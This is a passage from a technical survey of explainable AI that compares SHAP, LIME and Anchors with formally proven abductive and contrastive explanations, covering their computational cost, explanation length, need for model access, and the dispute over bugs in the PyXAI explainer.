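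The MNIST result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit carry much the same information, so two methods could each choose five pixels from the same stroke and have none in common.

Even a true lack of correlation would show only that the tools measure different things. It would be evidence against SHAP if the corrected scores were the right standard of importance, which is disputed.

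### The reply that SHAP answers another question

SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and the average output among the features. In the two-feature model, the output was 1 and the average is 0.75, so the gap is 0.25. It is reasonable to attribute part of that gap to x₂ being 1, since outputs are higher on average when x₂ is 1. Whether a feature's value is sufficient for the prediction is a separate question, as the admissions classifier showed.

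Huang and Marques-Silva rejected this objection in 2023. They could not see what the scores might mean if the most important feature can get zero while a useless one gets the largest score. They also quoted the 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko that laid the groundwork for SHAP. It states that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero.

In the formal version of that property, "no influence" means that learning the feature's value never changes the expected output, whatever else is already known. Learning the value of x₂ sometimes does change it, so the example does not contradict the mathematics. The property also does not imply that a feature with a score of zero has no influence. Still, a reader of the quotation could easily take the scores to mean something they don't, especially as Štrumbelj and Kononenko refer to "the prediction" and not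 to the average over other inputs.

An irrelevant feature belongs to no contrastive explanation, so reversing Clive's loan refusal never requires changing it. If such a feature had his highest SHAP score and he misread the score as advice, he might spend a year changing something that could not get him a loan by itself.

The statistician Christoph Molnar, who has written a book about SHAP, defends the method on practical grounds in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product, which is what most people would expect. The scores also match the model's structure when its output is a sum of curves, one for each feature. Molnar accepts that interpretation gets harder when features interact, but argues that a method that sometimes misleads can still do more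 good than harm. He adds that measuring whether it does would require a representative sample of real uses, which he considers infeasible.

The two-feature model is a case of pure interaction, because x₂ matters only when x₁ = 0. This limits Molnar's defence, since people use SHAP mainly on boosted trees and neural networks, whose features interact. It also limits the conclusion of Létoffé and colleagues, who say that the most significant findings in the many publications that use SHAP "ought to be reassessed". Reassessing a finding would be a sensible precaution if it depends on the ranking of a few interacting features, but the counterexamples give much less reason to doubt a finding based on a nearly additive model.

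### Which inputs to average over

SHAP's characteristic function averages over the features that aren't known, and researchers disagree about which values those features should take. A conditional expectation uses only values that occur together with the known ones. An interventional expectation draws the unknown features from their usual distribution regardless of the known values, so it can create combinations that never occur. The two expectations are equal if the features are independent, as in the calculations above.

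Suppose the input (0, 1) is impossible in the two-feature model and the other three inputs are equally likely.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, interventional | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Corrected score over F | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected score over possible inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Interventional SHAP gives x₂ extra credit for the output of 1.5 at (0, 1), an input that never occurs. If that input is excluded, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so each feature is enough by itself to determine the output, and both conditional SHAP and the corrected scores give the two features equal credit. The dispute about averages is therefore closely related to the dispute about U, and replacing SHAP with corrected scores does not avoid it.

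Interventional scores have an advantage when a model ignores a feature. Suppose the earlier model that bases its decision only on sex refuses men, who make up half of the applicants. For a husband, conditional SHAP gives 0.25 each to "male" and "husband", because knowing either one reveals the decision. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to "male" and 0 to "husband", which describes the model's behavior better and is more useful to someone checking for discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such cases the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers want a feature's score to reflect the information it carries about other features, while others object to crediting a feature that the model doesn't use.

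*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the main positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional scores for almost every purpose because conditional scores confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional scores for risk management because interventional scores test the model on inputs that never occur and can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. Another proposal keeps the interventional calculation but restricts it to realistic combinations.

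Another option is to replace unknown features with fixed baseline values. For the two-feature model, a baseline of (0, 0) makes the scores more misleading, with 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right average to use depends on the application. They give one example from credit risk and one from biology, and a different method does better in each. A rejected borrower wants to know how the bank's model works. A biologist may care about the model only as a way to find genes associated with a disease, so a gene the model ignored could still be worth reporting. On this view, a SHAP score is hard to interpret unless the person reporting it states which average it uses. The 2020 paper on Shapley-value explanations is more sceptical and advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

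### Testing whether people are misled

The counterexamples show that a score can differ from what a reader expects, but they don't show how often readers draw a false conclusion and act on it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the link between an explanation's correctness and people's understanding as "largely untested". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which examined 3,735 cases of people working with AI predictions and Shapley-based explanations, found that explanations could make people more confident without making their decisions more accurate. That is a reason for concern about SHAP, but corrected scores might have the same effect.

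*CoAX* (2026) used a design that could be adapted to compare SHAP scores with corrected scores. Participants predicted a model's output first without an explanation and then with one, which showed each feature's importance, either alone or with its direction. A new study could randomly assign people to see SHAP scores, corrected scores or no scores for the same predictions. It should also include a group who see random scores. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text, and found that they reliably did better with highlighted words, whether the words were chosen by LIME or at random. Without the random group, researchers might credit a score with a benefit that any highlighting would bring.

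The tasks should reflect the different questions people bring to an explanation. Participants could say which single change would reverse a decision, predict the output for a new person who shares some of the same values, and estimate whether a feature usually raises or lowers the output. SHAP has an advantage on the last task because corrected scores don't indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the output. If people with SHAP scores did worse on the first task than people with no scores, but were just as confident, that would be good evidence that the scores mislead people in Clive's position. The cases should come from models in use and real applicants, and many should be ones on which the two methods agree, because a study of only counterexamples would show only that people can be misled.

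## What proof costs in time, explanation length and model access

Guaranteeing that an explanation holds on every possible input takes computing time, tends to make the explanation longer, and usually requires access to the model itself. Heuristic explainers avoid much of this, although they are not always faster.

The deletion algorithm runs one reasoner query per feature, so it needs 14 queries for a row of the *Adult* census data and 784 for an MNIST digit. The total time depends even more on how long each query takes. A query takes a few additions for some models, but for others no known method is fast in every case.

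### Models that are easy to explain

Algorithms can find an abductive explanation for naive Bayes classifiers, decision trees and monotonic classifiers in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The admissions classifier, a naive Bayes model, gives the applicant with four yeses a total of 5.8 and admits anyone above zero. Changing a yes to a no would lower the total by 5.6 for the GPA, 5.4 for work experience, 2.2 for the first application and 1.3 for the exam. An explanation can leave out the exam and the first application, because changing both to no would lower the total by about 3.5, and the applicant would still be admitted. Leaving out the GPA or work experience as well could take the total below zero. Dropping features in order, from the smallest effect to the largest, until the next one could change the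 decision always gives a shortest explanation, and it takes little more work than sorting a list.

In a decision tree, any counterexample must follow a path to a leaf with a different class. The explainer checks whether each of those paths has a condition that contradicts one of the fixed values. If they all do, there is no counterexample. This check is quick because a tree has only as many paths as leaves, but finding a shortest explanation is NP-hard even for trees.

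A monotonic classifier never lowers its prediction when a feature rises. To test whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, the explainer runs the model just twice, with all the other features at their lowest values and then at their highest. In the earlier student marks example, fixing the quiz and project marks gives final marks of 8 and 8.5 in the two runs. Both are a B, so every combination of the other marks must also give a B.

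### Models that are hard to explain

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so a counterexample has to change enough votes to change the forest's prediction. Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva proved in 2021 that checking whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a random forest is Dᵖ-complete.

Dᵖ is the class of problems that combine a question from NP with one from co-NP. An NP question asks whether something exists that would be easy to verify once found, such as a counterexample. A co-NP question asks whether no such thing exists. Abductive explanations involve both, because no counterexample may match the explanation, but removing any feature must allow one. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Because the problem is Dᵖ-complete for random forests, a polynomial-time algorithm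 for it would make every NP problem solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

According to Ignatiev and colleagues, finding one abductive explanation for boosted trees is NP-hard, and finding a shortest one is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether something exists that works in every case, here a small set of features that preserves the prediction on every matching input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* notes that for neural networks, even a single sufficiency query is NP-complete.

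All of these results concern the worst case. SAT and SMT solvers often solve such problems in a fraction of a second, so finding out how long a proof takes for a particular model requires measurement.

### Timings on tabular data

Ignatiev and colleagues timed rigorous and heuristic explainers in their 2019 study of boosted trees. The table gives average times in seconds. Checking an anchor takes one query, while repairing it takes a full deletion pass.

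| Data set | LIME | Anchors | Check an anchor | Repair an anchor | Find a shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| *lending* | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| *recidivism* | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| *compas* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| *german* | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

On *compas*, repairing an anchor took less time than producing it. On *adult*, a repair took twice as long as Anchors and about as long as LIME. On the German credit data, a repair took 21 times as long as Anchors, and finding a shortest explanation took over a minute. Checking was quick on the other four data sets, so a developer could run Anchors first and use the reasoner only to confirm or correct the result.

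Izza and Marques-Silva also compared Anchors with their own explainer for random forests, which uses a SAT solver. Their explainer was faster on the great majority of the examples.

Yu and colleagues found an even larger speed advantage for proof. The times in their table, converted here to seconds per explanation, are averages over 62 versions of public data sets.

| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
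|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.196 |
| Anchors | 3.8 | 0.351 | 11.4 |
| LIME | 3.8 | 0.098 | 15.6 |
| SHAP | 42.6 | 0.006 | 183.1 |

The heuristic explainers are probably slow here because they run the model on many altered copies of the input. The rigorous explainer works on a formula that describes the model, so it doesn't need to run the model on those copies. SHAP was the fastest on boosted trees, probably because its software includes a dedicated algorithm for tree models.

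The comparison may make proof look faster than it is, because the program produced up to 20 explanations of each prediction and the first could have taken longer than the rest. Even if one explanation took as long as all 20 together, proof would still be faster than the heuristic explainers on decision lists and binarized networks, but slower than all of them on boosted trees.

Heuristic explainers are therefore not always faster, although these models were small. The largest binarized networks had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons.

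### Neural networks

On larger neural networks, Anchors is much faster than proof. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Anchors took an average of 0.56 seconds to explain a digit, while the paper's own method took 122 seconds to produce a proven explanation. For traffic signs, Anchors took 0.14 seconds and the proof almost three hours. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the traffic-sign network had about 600,000 parameters. Both proofs allowed each pixel's brightness to change by at most ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. SIS, the other heuristic method in the study, was slower than the proof on digits, at 323 seconds each, and usually returned an insufficient explanation.

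Proofs about neural networks often rely on bounds on neuron values. In a toy example from the same paper, the input is (0, 1, 1) and the network predicts class 2. The explainer fixes the last two features and lets the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Propagating such ranges through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the last two features are sufficient to guarantee the prediction. If the ranges had overlapped, the result would have been inconclusive, because they can include combinations of neuron values that no input produces.

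The paper's method saves time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network has wider ranges, but any set of features that passes the test there is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample doesn't change the original network's prediction, the program splits some merged neurons and tries again. The method reduced the average time by 36% to 56%, depending on the data set.

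Izza and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, until recently, rigorous explainers could handle only networks with a few tens of neurons. Restricting the guarantee to inputs near the one being explained had raised the limit to a few hundred, and the main bottleneck was then having to run thousands of queries one after another.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a program that reduces this bottleneck. FaVeX tests features in batches, splits a batch in half if it fails, and can switch to testing features one at a time. It also reuses work from earlier queries and starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous search. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, FaVeX cut the average time to explain a traffic sign prediction from 688 seconds to 30.

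Queries on larger networks often exceeded the 60-second limit. Under the usual definition, a feature stays in the explanation if its query times out. For the largest network, explaining a photograph this way took seven hours and produced no counterexamples. The explanations kept an average of 731 of the 1,024 pixels, but the program had not shown that any of them was necessary.

De Palma and colleagues propose a definition that treats timeouts separately. If a query times out, the program marks the feature as "unknown" and lets it vary while testing later features, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The average time for the same photographs fell to under two hours, and the program found counterexamples for 467 of the 733 pixels it kept.

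These explanations are still sufficient, but they may contain unnecessary features. In the paper's nine-feature example, the usual method keeps three features and the new one keeps four. The extra feature is unnecessary as long as the unknown feature stays fixed.

### Freeing many features at once

Changing several features together can change a prediction even when changing any one of them alone does not. The small network that computes x₁ OR x₂ predicts 1 for the input (1, 1). It still predicts 1 if either feature changes to 0, but it predicts 0 if both do. An explainer therefore can't test each feature separately and drop all those that leave the prediction unchanged.

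Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use a bound that covers a whole set of features. For each rival class i, a verifier finds a linear function that is at least as large as the rival's lead over the predicted class, everywhere in the neighbourhood. Let bᵢ be this function's value at the instance, which is normally negative, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that varying feature j can add to it. All the features in a set A can then vary together if

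bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

where the sum runs over the features j in A.

This resembles the calculation for the admissions classifier, except that the linear function only bounds the network's output. Each rival class has a budget of −bᵢ, and freeing a feature uses part of every budget. With several rivals, finding the largest set of features that fits every budget is NP-hard, so FAME instead calculates the largest share of any budget that each feature would use, and picks the feature with the smallest result. The paper gives an example with two rival classes and budgets of 10 and 20.

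| Feature | Uses of the budget of 10 | Uses of the budget of 20 | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees feature 3 first. It can then free feature 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 stays in the explanation.

The bound is loose when many features can vary, so FAME works in rounds. In each round, it limits how many more features may change and then recalculates the bound. The tighter bound often lets it free features it had to keep before.

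FAME does not guarantee a minimal explanation. Its bound overestimates how far each rival class can score above the predicted class, so it may keep a feature that could vary without changing the prediction. The explanation is still sufficient, and an exact explainer can remove unnecessary features afterwards if there is time.

On four small networks, this last step removed fewer than nine features on average, so skipping it lengthened explanations only slightly. (The paper's text gives the "distance to minimality" as 44 and 104 features for the two digit networks, but its table labels those figures as the size of the candidate set.) Without the last step, FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per explanation, compared with 14 to 185 seconds for the exact explainer VeriX+. FAME's explanations were also shorter on three of the four networks; on the fourth, they averaged 333 features, compared with 313 for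 VeriX+. ε was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The exact explainer ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in 32 minutes. The paper reports a lower average, 241, for the complete process, although the later steps can only free more pixels. The two averages may therefore cover different images.

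The table shows the current reach on colour images of 1,024 pixels.

| Explainer | Network | Parameters | ε | Pixels kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX | Two layers of 10 neurons | 31,000 | 0.05 | 352 | 26 seconds |
| FaVeX | Two layers of 50 neurons | 157,000 | 0.008 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| FaVeX, with unknowns | Three-layer convolutional | 218,000 | 0.031 | 462 | 19 minutes |
| FaVeX, with unknowns | Seven-layer convolutional | 17.2 million | 0.063 | 733 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
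| FAME, repeated rounds | Residual | Over 100,000 | 0.008 | 548 | 32 minutes |

The rows use different definitions, neighbourhoods and hardware, so they don't show how time grows with size. The result for the largest network is an average over just three images. Both convolutional networks were trained to resist small changes to the input, so an ordinary network of the same size might behave differently.

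Explanations cannot yet be proven minimal for networks like the last three in the table. Proofs over all of F are even further off, because every row covers only a neighbourhood of the image. De Palma and colleagues consider only feedforward networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They write that handling other architectures will require better verification methods.

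None of these explainers handles large language models. These models have billions of parameters, hundreds of times more than the largest network in the table, and an architecture that is harder to verify. Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues computed proven explanations for text classifiers in 2021, but those were small networks that labeled short texts. A heuristic explainer can at least run on a large language model, because it needs only the model's outputs.

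### How long the explanations are

The 2019 study also compared the length of anchors with the length of the explanations the reasoner produced by repairing or refining those anchors. The table gives the average number of features.

| Data set | Features available | Anchors | Subset-minimal | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| *lending* | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| *recidivism* | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
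| *compas* | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| *german* | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

On the German credit data, the proven explanations averaged 9.0 features, four times as many as the anchors, and even the shortest proven explanations averaged 6.3. The anchors were short partly because they were stated too broadly, but some of the extra features in the proven explanations may only rule out applicants who could not exist.

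Both 9.0 and 6.3 exceed the four or five interacting variables that people can process at once, according to research cited by Koriche and colleagues. That limit applies to someone trying to understand how the features combine. A person who only wants to know whether an explanation covers their own case can check nine conditions one at a time, as people do with eligibility rules for benefits.

Researchers in this field mostly use an explanation's length to judge how well people will understand it. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness, and Boumazouza and colleagues call a smaller explanation "strictly better", provided it remains sufficient. Neither paper tests whether readers understand shorter explanations better. The study in which students used anchors and LIME to predict a model's decisions would be easy to repeat with a third group who saw proven explanations, and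 the results would show whether these longer rules help people enough to justify the extra reading.

Length is a different problem for images, because readers look at highlighted pixels instead of reading a list. Highlighting 733 pixels would cover 72% of the photograph, which hardly narrows down what mattered. De Palma and colleagues make a similar complaint about a digit for which the usual method kept a large part of the image. The pixels with counterexamples were more useful because they suggested how the digit could turn into another one.

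An explanation can also use larger units than pixels. Prototype-based networks compare parts of an image with examples learned in training, such as a particular kind of beak, and base the prediction on the similarity scores. The usual explanation shows the prototypes that contributed most. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2026) shows that two images can have the same explanation of this kind and still receive different predictions. It proposes explanations that state conditions on the network's internal representation sufficient to guarantee the prediction, and it finds these conditions without a solver.

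A few prototypes should be easier to understand than hundreds of pixels. But the proof covers images that meet the conditions inside the network, and a person can't tell which images those are by looking at them. Two pictures of the same beak might get different similarity scores. The reader also has to trust that a prototype represents what it appears to show.

### Access to the model

Ignatiev and colleagues state that their method, unlike LIME and Anchors, needs a formula representing the model. A customer or journalist who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can't provide one, and a bank that rents its model from another company can't either. The owner may refuse to share the model because it is a trade secret, or because people could use the details to manipulate its decisions.

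A model's outputs are sometimes enough to prove an explanation. Anyone who could submit all 16 possible applications to the admissions classifier could prove an explanation of it from the answers. If a classifier is guaranteed to be monotonic, two runs are enough to test any set of features. But most models have too many possible inputs to try them all, and any untested input could be an exception.

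An outsider could also train a second model to imitate the first and explain the second model instead, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that the guarantee may not hold for the original. Another option is a sample-based explanation, which is guaranteed only for the inputs in the sample.

The access requirement matters less if the model's owner runs the explainer. If Clive's bank built its own model, it could give him a proven explanation without showing him the parameters. The bank might still be reluctant to give one, because each proven explanation reveals the model's decision for every applicant who matches it.

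Clive would have to trust the bank's proof, but a regulator with the power to inspect the model could check it. Checking an explanation takes much less work than finding one. One query shows that the features are sufficient, and one more for each feature in the explanation shows that none can be dropped. An explanation with nine features therefore takes ten queries to check, however many features the bank's data contain.

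## Whether tools that promise proofs deliver them

A regulator has another reason to check the bank's proof, because the program that produced it may have a bug. A reasoner proves that a formula has no solution. This guarantees an explanation only if the formula describes the model correctly and uses the definition of an explanation that the reader has in mind. In late 2025, two groups that both compute proven explanations disagreed publicly over a tool called PyXAI, and the dispute involved both conditions.

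PyXAI is a publicly available Python library from a computer science laboratory at the University of Artois in France. It explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In the *FAQ*, its developers contrast PyXAI's explanations with those of LIME and SHAP, and call PyXAI's correct because they reflect "the exact behaviour of the model".

### The test and the reply

Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who have made much of the case for proof, published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* in November 2025. They checked PyXAI's explanations of tree ensembles against the standard definitions, much as Ignatiev and colleagues had checked Anchors in 2019. An abductive explanation failed if its features did not guarantee the prediction or if it included an unnecessary feature. A contrastive explanation failed if changing its features could not change the prediction, or if changing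 fewer features would have been enough. They reported incorrect explanations on most of the data sets they tried.

PyXAI's developers replied on the project's website, in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admitted that a bug had made some explanations wrong, but said this was infrequent. Explanations failed to be minimal much more often, which the developers attributed to a difference in definitions.

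### A tie counted the wrong way

The bug concerned random forests with two classes, where the trees' votes can be tied. PyXAI did not apply the tie-breaking rule properly.

An invented forest with two trees shows the effect. The first tree votes yes if x₁ = 1, the second votes yes if x₂ = 1, and the forest predicts no if they tie. For the instance (1, 1), the forest predicts yes, and an explanation needs both features because changing either to 0 produces a tie. An explainer that counts ties as yes would drop one feature and return only the other, which does not guarantee the prediction. If the forest predicted yes on ties and the explainer counted them as no, the explainer would keep both features when either was enough.

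The developers expect such cases to be rarer in forests with more trees. That is plausible, because an explanation is insufficient for this reason only if the closest vote among the inputs that match it is an exact tie, and a larger forest has many more possible vote counts. An odd number of trees avoids ties. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 fixed the bugs that the study documented.

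The critics' next paper also contains an error on this point. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes how to encode a vote between classes 0 and 1 when ties go to class 0. Its formula for two classes requires at least n/2 votes for class 0, rounded down, to overturn a prediction of class 1, where n is the number of trees. With three trees, class 0 would therefore win with one vote against two. The paper's formula for any number of classes correctly requires two votes, so this is probably a misprint and not a bug in the program. But a program that followed the printed formula would find counterexamples that do not exist, and would keep features it could have dropped.

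### Exact values or conditions

The study used the definition that fixes features at the instance's exact values. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "A > 5". The developers illustrate the difference with a random forest that predicts positive when

(A > 5 and not A > 30) or (A > 5 and not B).

They suggest reading A as a patient's age, B as whether the patient has had a particular vaccine, and a positive prediction as permission to give a drug. Their example patient is 25 and unvaccinated, so the prediction is positive.

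With exact values, the only abductive explanation is "A = 25", because a 25-year-old gets a positive prediction with or without the vaccine. With conditions, there are two minimal explanations. The table shows how many of the 202 possible combinations of age (in whole years from 0 to 100) and vaccination status each one covers.

| Explanation | Patients covered |
|---|---|
| A = 25 | 2 |
| A > 5 and not A > 30 | 50 |
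| A > 5 and not B | 95 |

The last two explanations together cover all 120 patients with a positive prediction. "A > 5 and not B" would fail the study's test for minimality, because it uses both features and A = 25 alone is enough for a positive prediction. But neither of its conditions can be removed. Without "A > 5" it would cover unvaccinated toddlers, and without "not B" it would cover vaccinated 40-year-olds. The forest predicts negative for both groups.

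The developers argue that conditions also help to find faults in a model. A doctor who knows that children should not take the drug might see nothing wrong with "A = 25", but would be alarmed by "A > 5", which shows that the model would also approve the drug for some six-year-olds.

Inflated explanations, which the critics' group developed, would reveal the same fault by widening "A = 25" to "over 5 and at most 30". They would not produce "A > 5 and not B" from "A = 25", because B is no longer in the explanation. The critics do not generally object to conditions either. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) traces the use of operators other than "=" to a 2021 paper by the four people who wrote the PyXAI study.

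The two definitions also give different contrastive explanations. With exact values, the only one is {A}, since some other age would change the prediction. It does not specify which age, and changing A from 25 to 26 would make no difference. With conditions, one is to lower A to 5 or less, and the other is to raise A above 30 and add the vaccine. The developers prefer the second because a 25-year-old cannot become five. Under the study's test, the second would be too large, because changing A alone can be enough to change the prediction.

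Conditions also have a drawback, because they can produce several explanations that mean nearly the same thing. In one example from the documentation, the instance has A₁ = 33, and PyXAI treats both "A₁ > 20" and "A₁ > 30" as minimal explanations. The second is redundant, because any value over 30 is also over 20. Checking for unnecessary conditions does not remove this redundant explanation, since it has only one condition.

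The critics had some reason to expect exact values. In *Sufficient Reasons*, PyXAI's page about boosted trees, the developers define an abductive explanation as a subset of the instance's "characteristics", and their example begins with "A₁ = 4". Someone who had read only that page would probably have chosen the same test.

The difference in definitions can account for unnecessary features, but not for insufficient explanations. Suppose every patient who meets certain conditions gets a positive prediction. If the patient whose prediction is being explained meets them, so does any patient with exactly the same values for the features in those conditions, and that patient also gets a positive prediction. An abductive explanation that is correct by PyXAI's definition should therefore pass the study's test for sufficiency, provided that both cover the same inputs. Any failure must have had another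 cause, such as the tie-breaking bug.

### Conditions that contradict each other

A difference in definitions also cannot account for a contrastive explanation that leaves the prediction unchanged. The developers blame these failures on a missing domain theory, the rules that connect the conditions. A reasoner that receives "A > 5" and "A > 30" as separate true/false variables has no information that both are about the same number. Unless a rule states that A > 30 implies A > 5, it will consider patients who are over 30 but not over 5.

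For the 25-year-old in the developers' example, the explanations happen to be the same with or without this rule. Another small forest, also invented for illustration, shows why the rule matters. It has three trees, and the majority decides:

- The first votes yes if A > 5.
- The second votes yes unless A > 30.
- The third votes yes unless B is true.

All three trees vote yes for the same patient. Changing only the patient's age cannot change the prediction, because everyone is either over 5 or at most 30. At least one of the first two trees therefore votes yes, and the third still does too, which makes a majority. Without the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5, the reasoner can make the first two trees vote no by setting "A > 5" to false and "A > 30" to true. It would then wrongly report that changing the patient's age alone can reverse the prediction.

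| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | Any two of "A > 5", "not A > 30" and "not B" | "not B"; "A > 5 and not A > 30" |
| Contrastive explanations (conditions to reverse) | Any two of the three | "A > 5" and "not B"; "not A > 30" and "not B" |

The abductive explanations without the rule are all sufficient, but two of them include an unnecessary condition about age, as usually happens when a domain constraint is left out. Unlike a husband who has never married, an impossible patient whose age is both over 30 and at most 5 is not a point of F, so even someone who wants explanations to cover all of F has to exclude such patients.

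Many combinations of true and false conditions can be impossible when a model tests one feature against several thresholds. With k thresholds, there are 2ᵏ combinations, but the feature's values fall into only k + 1 intervals. The boosted trees for iris flowers in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* test petal length against four thresholds, so only five of the 16 combinations are possible. With 20 thresholds, only 21 of more than a million combinations would be possible.

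In one of the study's examples, PyXAI gave x₁ ≤ 6.5 as a contrastive explanation for a random forest's prediction, although changing x₁ could not change that prediction. The developers report that PyXAI returns a correct condition, x₇ ≤ 0.411, when the domain theory is switched on. They explain an error the study found with boosted trees similarly.

This defence is only partly convincing, because the domain theory is optional. PyXAI's *Explainer Principles* presents it as an option for avoiding impossible explanations, and users switch it on by declaring the type of each feature. Some rules do need a declaration. If a data set stores colour in three columns named Red, Green and Blue, nothing in the trained model shows that exactly one of them must be true. But a program can work out without a declaration that a number above 30 is also above 5. Izza and colleagues build this rule into their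 encoding for every pair of neighbouring thresholds, so a user cannot forget it. A tool advertised as correct should do the same.

The developers are right, though, that nobody can test correctness if "the specification considered in the evaluation is not the right one". A fair test has to state whether explanations consist of exact values or conditions, and which inputs they cover. The developers write that the right definitions change the results "a lot", but they give no new failure rates. Someone could measure those rates by repeating the study on the repaired version, with the domain theory on, and testing whether each condition, rather than each feature, is necessary.

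### Ways to check an explainer

Marques-Silva writes in his 2026 paper that formal guarantees "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs". The simplest validation is to compare the explainer's version of the model with the model itself. This check could have caught an error in PyXAI that its developers fixed in version 2.0.0. XGBoost computes each prediction by adding the outputs of the trees to a base score. PyXAI had supported XGBoost only up to release 1.7.3, and it produced wrong predictions and explanations with newer releases, which stored the base score differently.

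Suppose the base score contributes −0.85 and the trees add 0.5, for a total of −0.35, so the model refuses the application. An explainer that left out the base score would get 0.5 and explain an approval instead. Its proofs could be valid, but they would apply to a different model. Running the original model and the explainer's version on a few thousand records would probably expose this kind of mistake, but it might miss the tie-breaking bug if none of those records produced a tie.

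Individual explanations are easier to refute than to confirm. Anyone with access to the model can check a claimed counterexample by running the model on it and seeing whether the prediction changes. But when a reasoner finds no counterexample, the user has to trust its answer. Many SAT solvers can write out a proof for a simpler program to check, but this catches only errors in the solver, not errors in the formula that describes the model.

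A second explainer with a separately written encoding can catch mistakes in the formula. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compared PyXAI with a new explainer that uses a form of logic programming instead of a SAT solver. The new explainer finished every task on decision trees, but PyXAI was better at listing all the contrastive explanations on random forests. The comparison covered how often each tool finished and the number and length of its explanations, but not whether the two tools agreed. The averages came from whichever predictions each tool completed, so a difference between them is not evidence of a bug. A better check would compare the full lists of explanations for predictions that both tools completed. If the tools use the same definition and the same U, any difference between the lists means that at least one tool is wrong.

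The most thorough remedy is to prove that the explainer is correct. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, did this for monotonic classifiers with Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved that existing algorithms for these classifiers always return correct explanations, and that the algorithms also work for a larger family called stable classifiers. They then extracted a working program from the proofs, which avoided the bugs a programmer might add when translating the algorithms by hand. Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, worked on listing explanations, again for monotonic classifiers.

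Monotonic classifiers are a natural place to start verifying explainers, because the explainer can test a set of features by running the model twice, without a solver or a formula that describes the model. A random forest generally needs both, so a verified explainer for forests would also require a proof that the formula represents the trees and their votes correctly, including ties. The guarantee for monotonic classifiers holds only if the model is in fact monotonic. If a bank's model approves one applicant but refuses an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income, the explanations may be wrong even if the explainer has no bugs.

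Coq can prove only that a program meets the definition its programmers wrote. Given a correct definition of how the forest votes, it could have caught the tie-breaking bug, but it could not have shown whether "A > 5 and not B" should count as a minimal explanation.
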